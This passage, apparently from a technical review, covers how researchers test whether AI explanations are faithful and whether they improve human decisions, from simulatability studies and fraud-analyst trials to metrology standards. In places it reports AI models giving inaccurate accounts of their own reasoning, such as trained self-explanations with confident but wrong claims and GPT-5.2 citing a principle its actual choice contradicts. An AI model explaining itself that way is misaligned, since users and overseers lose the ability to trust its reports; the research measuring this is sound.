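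Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found much weaker agreement. They used the same set of factual questions but asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match 50% of the time.

Explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but they raised a weaker language model's average accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of this gap may exist because people had to guess every time, while the models could apparently decline. An explanation could therefore raise a model's score just by making it answer more often. People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than a gain of two percentage points in accuracy would justify.

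Language models may also ignore the explanation and do the task themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with classifiers that sort texts by topic, emotion or occupation. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the class names. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without seeing any of its outputs.

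Adding explanations changed few predictions. For one set of medical occupations, one method linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth", while another listed "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence against it. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. Explanations helped more on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

Researchers can replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1" so that the predictor has to learn from the examples and explanations, but Poché and colleagues found that an explanation could then score well by revealing which label meant what. Their dummy explanation, which only named the class, beat every real method. They recommend including this dummy in such tests, using many cases where the model is wrong, and trying several language models as predictors.

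Suppose a credit model agrees with experienced loan officers 95% of the time. A test that includes many of the model's errors, so that the model and the officers disagree on half the cases, is a good measure of people's knowledge of the model. But it doesn't show how much explanations would improve predictions for ordinary applicants, so the bank should also report results for a typical sample.

### Do self-explanations help?

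Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of predictions based on an explanation that match the model's actual answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would predict the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find. On the factual questions, precision was between 77% and 84%, and it was essentially unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations.

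Precision isn't compared with how well people predict the model without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. It also leaves out questions that the explanation doesn't settle, which favours narrow explanations. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is the variety of questions that an explanation settles.

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without the explanation. They took cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and paired each case with another that differed in at most two features. Each predictor saw the model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second. Self-explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 0.11 to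 0.37. But for the ten models whose figures they list, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Any sensible explanation of a case might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Models being predicted | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
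|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the other model's explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the model having special knowledge of how it reached its answer.

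*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, based on odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. A predictor had to say whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. For instance, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

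Three tools that read a model's internal activity, including the natural language autoencoders described earlier, gave the predictor no advantage over reading the conversation. Such tools had helped investigators find behaviour trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training leaves traces that stand out from the conversation, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually in the conversation itself. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

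They also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A bank that tests explanations with a weak language model could therefore choose explanations that would mislead its experienced staff.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of special self-knowledge. When they trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. This is another reason to be cautious about the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, though it doesn't directly contradict their result, which came from comparing written explanations from larger models.

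### When a wrong explanation gives the right prediction

An unfaithful explanation can still help people predict a model's decisions. For example, a letter might cite the length of the loan when the credit model relies on the total interest due, which usually rises with length. Mayne and colleagues take better predictions as a sign that an explanation is faithful, while Hong and Roth say their results do not show that the explanations are faithful. Hong and Roth's position is safer unless the test includes cases where the stated reason and the likely alternatives lead to different predictions.

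In the credit example, a tester could compare two loans of $10,000 with simple interest. One lasts five years at 8% and costs $4,000 in interest, and the other lasts six years at 5% and costs $3,000. People who believe the explanation will expect the model to treat the six-year loan as riskier, but the model will treat it as safer.

In one such case from Mayne and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, the same principle should have led to the same choice, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

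This design works only for alternative reasons that the tester has thought of. A bank could estimate how many others the test misses by running it on a reference model whose real reasons the bank knows, and counting the false explanations that still lead people to predict correctly.

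## Testing whether people decide better

A loan officer who can predict what a model will do may still lend to the wrong people, because they also need to know when the model is wrong. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people's success at predicting a model did not indicate how well explanations helped them with a real task. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to run a trial in which people make decisions that someone can check.

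### Separating the explanation from the output

A full trial has four conditions, called arms. The percentages here are invented.

| Arm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Loan officer alone | 65% |
| AI alone | 78% |
| Officer who sees the AI's output | 75% |
| Officer who sees the output and an explanation | 76% |

The output alone accounted for 10 of the 11 points gained between the first and last arms, and the explanation added only one. A vendor who compared only those two arms could advertise the full 11-point gain. The bank would also have made better decisions by using the output without the officers.

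Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe the same comparisons in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*. They warn that even if explanations really did improve people's decisions, this would not prove the explanations correct, since people may adapt their judgement to wrong ones.

Researchers can assign different people to each arm, or show each person the case, then the AI's output, then the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses the second design, which shows how each addition changes a person's decision. This design needs fewer people, but the extra time to think could improve the final answer even if the explanation is useless.

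### What to count

Decision accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and decision time is how long each one takes. Three other outcomes show how people treat the AI's output:

- **Over-reliance** is the share of wrong outputs that people follow.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of right outputs that people reject.
- **Error detection** is the share of errors that people notice. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) measures it by planting errors in written reasoning, and also records whether people pick the step that contains the error.

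Studies define reliance differently. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts unnecessary doubt about a correct output as under-reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists 13 measures of reliance. Some of these measures require people to answer before they see the output. Without that first answer, a tester can't tell whether an officer who wrongly refused a loan was following the AI's output or would have refused it anyway.

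Average accuracy can hide a large change in reliance. Suppose officers judge 100 applications, and the AI is right about 80 of them.

| | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 68 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Decision accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 15% | 7.5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |

The explanations made the officers follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the gains and losses cancelled out. If the AI became less accurate, the losses would outweigh the gains. For example, if a recession cut its accuracy to 60% and the officers kept the same habits, they would be right 75% of the time without explanations and 67.5% with them.

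### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% if the rise is real (80% power), with the usual 5% threshold for significance.

Decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

This formula assumes that the decisions are independent. Decisions by the same officer tend to be alike, so the bank has to multiply the result by the design effect:

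Design effect = 1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation between one person's decisions

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The bank needs 1,250 × 2.9 = 3,625 decisions per group, or about 181 people. Without the correction it would have recruited only 63.

Asking each person for more decisions helps only a little. With 40 decisions each, the bank still needs about 153 people per group, and it would need at least 125 however many decisions each person made. Over-reliance is harder to study because it can be measured only on cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong on four of the 20 cases each person sees, detecting a rise in over-reliance from 40% to 45% takes about 500 people per group.

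### What the pooled trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, usually by expressing each difference in standard deviations. One meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. People who saw an AI's output and an explanation did better than people without any support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did better than people who saw only the output by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16).

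If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is a gain of less than one point. A single trial would need about 1,900 people per group to detect it reliably, which may be one reason individual studies disagree.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomization or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The gain also did not differ significantly by kind of explanation. It was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

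Other meta-analyses compare the performance of a person and an AI together with that of whichever does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that the combination did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, estimates the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations. Neither figure isolates the effect of explanations, but both suggest that people often fail to recognise when they should defer to the AI.

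### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Most trials use volunteers on simplified tasks. Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, took part in two experiments with professionals doing their usual work. In both, the same three analysts reviewed online purchases that were hard for a model to classify.

The first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), gave the analysts equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases. Accuracy was 62% with the transaction data alone and 51% when the analysts also saw the model's risk score. Adding an explanation raised it to between 57% and 60%, depending on the method. Explanations seem to have helped compared with the score alone, though the gain was not significant. Analysts who had the data, score and explanation were faster than with the data alone, but no more accurate.

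Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions per arm. They also added two placebo explanations, one showing randomly chosen features and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Possible revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
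|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter are attribution methods for models built from decision trees. None of the three real methods significantly improved any measure of correctness over the score alone, and together they made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos produced about the same results as the real explanations.

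Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because someone who approved every purchase would catch no fraud but still be right about 85% of the time, more often than participants in any arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated lost revenue, counting a missed fraud as almost four times as costly as a wrongly blocked sale of the same value. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy and lost the most revenue, although neither difference from the score alone was significant.

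The experiment is better evidence against large benefits than against small ones. With 500 transactions per arm, it could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about seven points or more, even if the decisions were independent. Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and they worked through the arms in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. The contrast with the first experiment still shows how much a conclusion can depend on the fraud rate and on which outcome is measured.

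### When explanations have helped

Explanations may need to be paired with feedback to improve decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. The typical study lasted one session, had about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

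This is plausible, because people who learn the outcomes can discover which explanations tend to accompany the AI's errors. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none assigned it at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. A bank would also struggle to give its loan officers feedback, because they may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Training the officers on old loans with known outcomes could be a partial substitute.

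In an experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), explanations of individual predictions raised users' accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, explanations reduced over-reliance among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among those who do.

The format of an explanation and its audience can also affect over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on decisions about teaching. Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. When participants saw both, online workers answered wrongly in 84% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and tutors in 72%. A trial with online workers may therefore exaggerate how easily experts are misled.

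Explanations may also work better when people have to think about them. *First Impressions* (2026) describes a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The benefit may have come partly from the reflection. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that gets guided reflection without explanations.

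*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found no conclusive benefit from explanations. Participants could sometimes tell when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change how well they did this. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of participants' accuracy. For a bank with a limited budget, improving the model may therefore be a safer way to get better decisions than explaining it.

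### Satisfaction and trust ratings

Asking people what they think of an explanation takes much less effort than checking their decisions. Two questionnaires are common. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Robert Hoffman and others, asks people how far they agree that, for example, an explanation is detailed enough and useful for their goals. The System Causability Scale, by Andreas Holzinger and others, has ten statements and is modeled on a software usability questionnaire.

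Hoffman's group asked judges whether each statement belonged in the scale and checked that people's answers were consistent across statements. Holzinger's group demonstrated its scale on a tool that predicts heart disease, which shows how to use the scale but does little to validate it. None of these steps tests whether people who give high ratings make better decisions.

The second fraud experiment gives good reason to doubt that people's confidence and ratings show whether an explanation helps them decide better. The analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME. They also rated the available information more highly with LIME, but their decisions were no better. When the explanations were random or irrelevant, their ratings fell sharply, so they could recognise a bad explanation, but their decisions were no worse.

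Trust can accompany worse performance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning that contained errors and found that those who reported more trust tended to notice fewer of the errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) offers one explanation from interviews. Six participants accepted a wrong result because the process looked reasonable, and four did so because the result came with supporting evidence.

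*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared people's ratings with their scores on an objective test of whether they understood how the features worked. People who trusted the system more, or found the explanations more useful, were more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong, so neither rating was significantly related to performance. People who scored higher on the test performed better. The test therefore seems more informative than the ratings, although people who are good at the task may simply be good at the test too.

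Much of the research on trust relies on what people report. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that software engineers trusted a code-review system more when it gave full explanations. Such a result is useful to a company that wants people to adopt its system, but more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before.

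Ratings can still show whether people find an explanation confusing, which is relevant to NIST's requirement that explanations be meaningful. A bank could use these ratings to reject unreadable letters before it pays for a trial.

### Do automatic scores predict better decisions?

If deletion or insertion scores predicted how much an explanation would help people, a bank could skip most trials. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent features. They collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, on tasks that included fraud, credit and risks in pregnancy. Everyone used the same screen, which showed the four features with the largest attributions and short written reasons based on them. For comparison, some cases had no explanation.

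The table shows four of the versions. The last three columns are odds ratios. In the accuracy and confidence columns, a value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation. In the clarity column, it means higher odds than the average for all the versions.

| How absent features are filled in | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
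|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| From the data, each feature separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| From similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| From cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The versions with the best deletion score and the best insertion score were the two that people found most confusing. The version they found clearest had one of the worst insertion scores. Across individual cases, none of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

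No version significantly changed accuracy, but several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Their concern is reasonable, but they did not report how often people followed wrong outputs, so the study does not show that over-reliance increased.

They conclude that the metrics are decoupled from usefulness, which goes further than their analysis, because they tested whether the metrics predicted clarity and confidence but not accuracy. The accuracy results are also imprecise. For the version that uses zeros, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with them could be from 68% to 82%.

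*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared automatic scores with the accuracy of people's decisions. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 on one set of images, and between −0.12 and 0.07 on another. But those scores measured how well a heatmap covered the labelled object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Colin and colleagues used deletion scores, but compared them with people's predictions of the model.

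The second fraud experiment provides more direct evidence because it included placebo explanations made of random features. These should do badly on any reasonable test of faithfulness, yet the analysts decided about as well with them as with LIME or TreeSHAP. If real and random explanations lead to equally good decisions on a task, even a valid faithfulness score cannot predict which will help more on it.

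Faithfulness may still matter in other settings. A better test would use a reference model and a task on which explanations are known to help. Researchers could give some people the correct explanations and others explanations with one, two or three wrong features, then compare how often each group caught the model's errors. If the groups did equally well, people would not be using the content of the explanations. If performance fell with each added wrong feature, researchers could check which automatic metrics also fell.

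## Making results agree between laboratories

A regulator may want to repeat a bank's test of its explanations, and a buyer may want to compare scores from two vendors that used different laboratories. In an invented example, five laboratories receive the same credit model, loan applications and explanations. Each measures comprehensiveness four times and reports the mean.

| Laboratory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
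|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The highest laboratory mean is 0.19 above the lowest, although single runs within each laboratory have a standard deviation of only 0.02. A laboratory that saw only its own runs would therefore overestimate the precision of its result.

### How far apart two results can be

ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is the agreement between results from one laboratory under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement between results from different laboratories. The calculation for the example has four steps:

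1. The variance of the five means is 0.00535.
2. Some of that is noise between runs. Single runs have a variance of 0.02², or 0.0004, so the mean of four runs has a noise variance of 0.0001. Subtracting it leaves 0.00525 for differences between laboratories.
3. A single run in a randomly chosen laboratory varies for both reasons, so its variance is 0.00525 + 0.0004 = 0.00565. The square root, 0.075, is the reproducibility standard deviation.
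4. The difference between two such results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and 95% of differences should be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × 0.075, or 0.21. This is the reproducibility limit.

So if one vendor's laboratory reports 0.60 and another's reports 0.45, the gap is no evidence that the first vendor's explanations are better. The same gap within one laboratory would be strong evidence, because two single runs there should differ by less than about 0.06. More runs would hardly help the buyer, because the limit between laboratories would still be 0.20 even if every laboratory ran the test a thousand times.

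Five laboratories give only a rough estimate of the limit. If their biases follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the limit runs from about 0.13 to 0.58, so a real study should recruit more laboratories.

Sarpong and Commey propose a series of checks for attribution methods that disagree, and the same checks suit laboratories that disagree. The investigator confirms that both sides used the same model output and the same features, then compares their reference inputs and their treatment of absent features. Next, the investigator checks how much each result changes with a larger computing budget. The disagreement counts as substantive only if all of this matches.

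Suppose these checks show that laboratories 2 and 4 replaced removed features with zeros, while the other three used an average applicant's values. The reproducibility limit for those three alone is 0.12, so a one-line instruction about the reference input might remove much of the disagreement, although three results are too few to be sure.

The laboratories could also score a second explanation method. If they got 0.38, 0.50, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.47, each would find it worse than the first, by 0.03 to 0.05. Chemists plot such pairs of results on a Youden diagram, with one sample on each axis and one point for each laboratory. Points along a rising diagonal show that each laboratory has a bias that affects both samples. A buyer could then trust a comparison made within one laboratory, even though scores from different laboratories can't be compared directly. The comparison would be unreliable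 if the bias depended on the explanation method, as when a change of reference input reversed the bank's comparison of its two methods.

### What cholesterol testing has

*Reference Data and Benchmarktest for AI* (Schäffter, 2024), a presentation from Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, uses cholesterol in blood serum to illustrate how good data depend on measurement science. Two hospitals can compare a patient's cholesterol results because chemists have developed five things that explanation scoring mostly lacks.

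Chemists who test cholesterol agree on what they are measuring, which is its concentration in the serum. The nearest equivalent for explanations is Shanklin and colleagues' faithfulness specification, but it is a template, and laboratories have not agreed on a completed version for any common use, such as refusal letters. Researchers also define terms differently. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) defines plausibility as closeness to the ground truth, but many other researchers use the word for how convincing an explanation looks, so a company that orders a plausibility test could receive a measurement of either.

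Chemists also follow a written procedure for treating the sample and calculating the result. For explanations, toolkits such as Quantus come closest, since their code fixes much of the calculation but leaves the settings to users. Formulas also leave some details of the calculation unspecified. In the three-feature risk model, the order x1, x2, x3 has a deletion area of 0.567 if the program draws straight lines between the points of the curve, but 0.55 if it averages the four points.

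Laboratories can check their cholesterol measurements against a reference material, a batch of serum with a certified concentration. Reference models and datasets with known answers could provide the same kind of check for explanations. PTB already runs a similar service, TraCIM, which supplies test data for checking the algorithms in measurement software (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025, *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*). Schäffter presents a version for medical AI. The customer's software marks areas of the heart in MRI images, and the service uses a metric to compare the result with a reference and sends the customer a test report. PTB could likewise send out a small model with explanations and known scores. A laboratory whose program returned 0.55 instead of the known 0.567 would learn that it had read the formula differently.

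Such a check shows that the program works on the reference model, but the program may still fail on other models. Processed serum used as a reference material sometimes reacts differently from fresh serum in a hospital's analyser, so a laboratory can measure the certified value correctly and still get its patients' values wrong. Clinical chemists call a reference material commutable if it behaves like patients' samples. Nobody has shown that the small reference models used to test explanation programs are commutable with a large credit or language model.

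To compare cholesterol laboratories, an organiser sends each one a portion of the same serum. Explanation researchers have leaderboards instead, such as the one planned for PTB's EXACT platform, where a single organiser scores everyone's methods. A leaderboard doesn't show how much the scores would differ if a second laboratory evaluated the same methods. Comparing laboratories that evaluate explanations would be fairly easy, because an organiser can send them all exact copies of a model file, while portions of serum always differ slightly.

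Finally, medical laboratories have a chain of calibrations. A hospital calibrates its analyser with a material whose cholesterol value comes from a reference laboratory. The reference laboratory adds to a sample a known amount of cholesterol containing a heavier isotope, measures the ratio of heavy to ordinary cholesterol, and uses it to calculate the amount of ordinary cholesterol. Explanation scores have no such chain, and it is less obvious what reference measurement it would start from.

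### Traceability without a unit

Duncan's *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* describes how these institutes provide traceability to the International System of Units. Comprehensiveness is a difference between two probabilities, so it has no unit, but that alone does not prevent traceability. The ratio of two lengths has no unit either, and a laboratory can trace both lengths. The international vocabulary of measurement also accepts an agreed procedure as the reference.

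A chain of comparisons for explanation scores could start with a published procedure. Two institutes would write separate programs for it, run both on a set of reference models and publish the scores on which the programs agreed. A bank would check that its own software reproduced those scores before using it on its credit model. This would show that the bank had calculated what the procedure specifies, but not that the procedure measures faithfulness.

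The chain would also have to identify the exact model. Zeuner and Couvreur warn that AI applications can change their behaviour after they enter service, which they compare to drift in an instrument. Schäffter gives the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% in March 2023 to 51.1% in June. A laboratory that ran an explanation test on "GPT-4" in March and repeated it in June would have tested two different models under the same name.

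### Hardness tests and psychological tests

Engineers have long measured hardness, a property defined by the test used to measure it. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into steel with a small force, adds a larger force, removes the larger one and measures how much deeper the cone has gone. The hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 mm, so a depth of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. With another cone or another force, the number would mean something else, and engineers convert between hardness scales with tables that hold only for similar metals. The tests don't approximate an underlying hardness, but the numbers are still useful because engineers have learned how they relate to wear and strength.

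Explanation scores could follow this example. A laboratory would report "0.43 on procedure P" rather than a "faithfulness" score. Procedure P would specify the reference input, the number of features removed and the formula. Buyers would at least know that two such scores were comparable but, unlike the engineers, they would not know what the scores predict. In the study of eight kinds of Shapley value, for instance, deletion scores were not associated with clarity or confidence.

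Psychologists also fix their test procedures, down to the wording and the time limit, but they check what the test measures too. Two clinics that give the same anxiety questionnaire in the same way may agree closely even if it mostly measures reading ability. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional associations publish, therefore base validity on the evidence for a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Test developers check whether scores agree with other measures of the same trait, correlate only weakly with measures of different traits, and predict relevant behaviour. They also publish norms so that readers can compare a score with other people's. For AI explanations, the score of a random explanation could serve as a very simple norm.

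Which example fits depends on the claim. If a letter states that typical debts would bring an applicant's predicted risk below 45%, an agreed procedure can settle the matter, because the claim is about the result of running the model with typical debts. If a vendor claims that its explanations are faithful in general, or that they help loan officers, it also needs the kind of evidence psychologists collect.

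### Which official programmes cover explanations

NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* (SI here means "super intelligence," not the system of units) lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics that each need their own set of measurements. It describes interpretability measurements as under investigation and gives no metric for explanations.

In 2023, EURAMET, the association of Europe's national metrology institutes, published a research topic called *Machine learning for metrology*, which called for a general framework covering uncertainty, explainability and terminology. Its more specific *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for quantitative metrics of explainability, accuracy and robustness, and for benchmark procedures using standardized real-world data. Projects could last three years, with an expected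 average of €2.1 million from the EU. The 2025 topic was not funded, according to EURAMET's *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation*.

MAIBAI, a project on breast screening, did get funding. According to the University of Ljubljana's *MAIBAI*, the project runs from 2023 to 2026, and its final goal is a metrological framework for AI assessment and explainability in diagnostic imaging. It tests AI tools on a large database of real mammograms. EURAMET's *Improved cancer diagnosis using image-based AI software* lists "quantitative performance metrics and methods for supporting explainability" among the planned results. These cover metrics for the AI's performance and methods for explaining the AI, but it is unclear whether they include metrics for the explanations.

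Other programmes address the general problem without naming explanations. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists open questions for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including how evaluators can tell whether a test measures the intended concept, combine results from different evaluations, and decide what a report must contain. All of these apply to explanation scores. The question closest to explanations is when using a model's reasoning and hidden activations can make measurements more reliable than using outputs alone. Evaluators would then be using the reasoning as a measuring instrument, so its accuracy would matter.

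In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for designing AI evaluations and took comments on it until 6 October. NIST's announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), explains that TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and that an organization puts its system through a set of "events", as in an athletics competition. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes four stages in which the organization states its objectives, decides what to measure and how, carries out the tests, and interprets the results.

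The announcement and its abstract do not mention explanations, but a bank could choose to measure the accuracy of its refusal letters. A second bank could measure something else, or the same thing in another way. The draft has no fixed list of tests, so it may improve each bank's evaluation without making the two comparable.

Two smaller efforts also leave explanations out. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which started in July 2026, tests volunteers' models on unseen data, beginning with three image-analysis tasks. Vinnova's *Metrologically based methods and tools* (2026) describes a Swedish planning grant of 245,000 kronor for a new proposal to EURAMET, based on item response theory. Psychologists use this theory to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of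 answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%. Applied to explanations, the theory could separate weak explanation methods from cases that are hard to explain. But the simplest form assumes one underlying ability, and metrics that rank explanation methods in opposite orders suggest there may be several.

Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act, which Schäffter quotes under its draft number, gives metrology institutes a legal role. The European Commission must work with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities to "encourage as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Accuracy most naturally means the accuracy of the system's output. Explanation metrics might count as other performance metrics, but Article 15(2) does not require the Commission to treat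 them that way, and a duty to encourage is weak. Schäffter goes further than Article 15(2) by listing explainability among the requirements for certifying AI quality.

### What another laboratory needs to know

Laboratories can improve their reports without waiting for any of these programmes. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers the question, method and evidence in studies that use additive attributions, which divide an output among the features. Researchers must state, for example, whether they clipped or smoothed the attributions or took their absolute values before showing them, because a second laboratory can't recover the original numbers from a coloured picture.

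One of the checklist's two completed examples describes exact Shapley values for a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference cases, and reports an infidelity of 0.012 with random noise of 0.1. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. These details are enough to interpret the attributions, and much more than many papers provide, but they aren't enough to reproduce the score. The example does not give the number of applications or noise samples, the scale of the noise, or the uncertainty of the result, so a second laboratory that got 0.015 could not tell whether the two results disagreed.

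The table adapts the checklist for a laboratory that wants to repeat a faithfulness score. The entries are invented, and the rows on the claim, the cases and the individual scores go beyond the checklist.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Replacing the two named features with typical values lowers the predicted risk |
| Model and output | Model file and its checksum (a code that changes if the file changes); probability of default |
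| Features | 14 columns; reports from the two credit bureaus change together |
| Explanation method | TreeSHAP with 1,000 listed reference cases; signed values, not clipped or smoothed |
| Cases | 200 refused applications, with the rule for drawing them |
| Metric | Comprehensiveness for the top two features; average applicant as reference input; mean over cases |
| Software | Names, versions, random seeds and every setting, including defaults |
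| Result | Mean, uncertainty budget and the score for each application |
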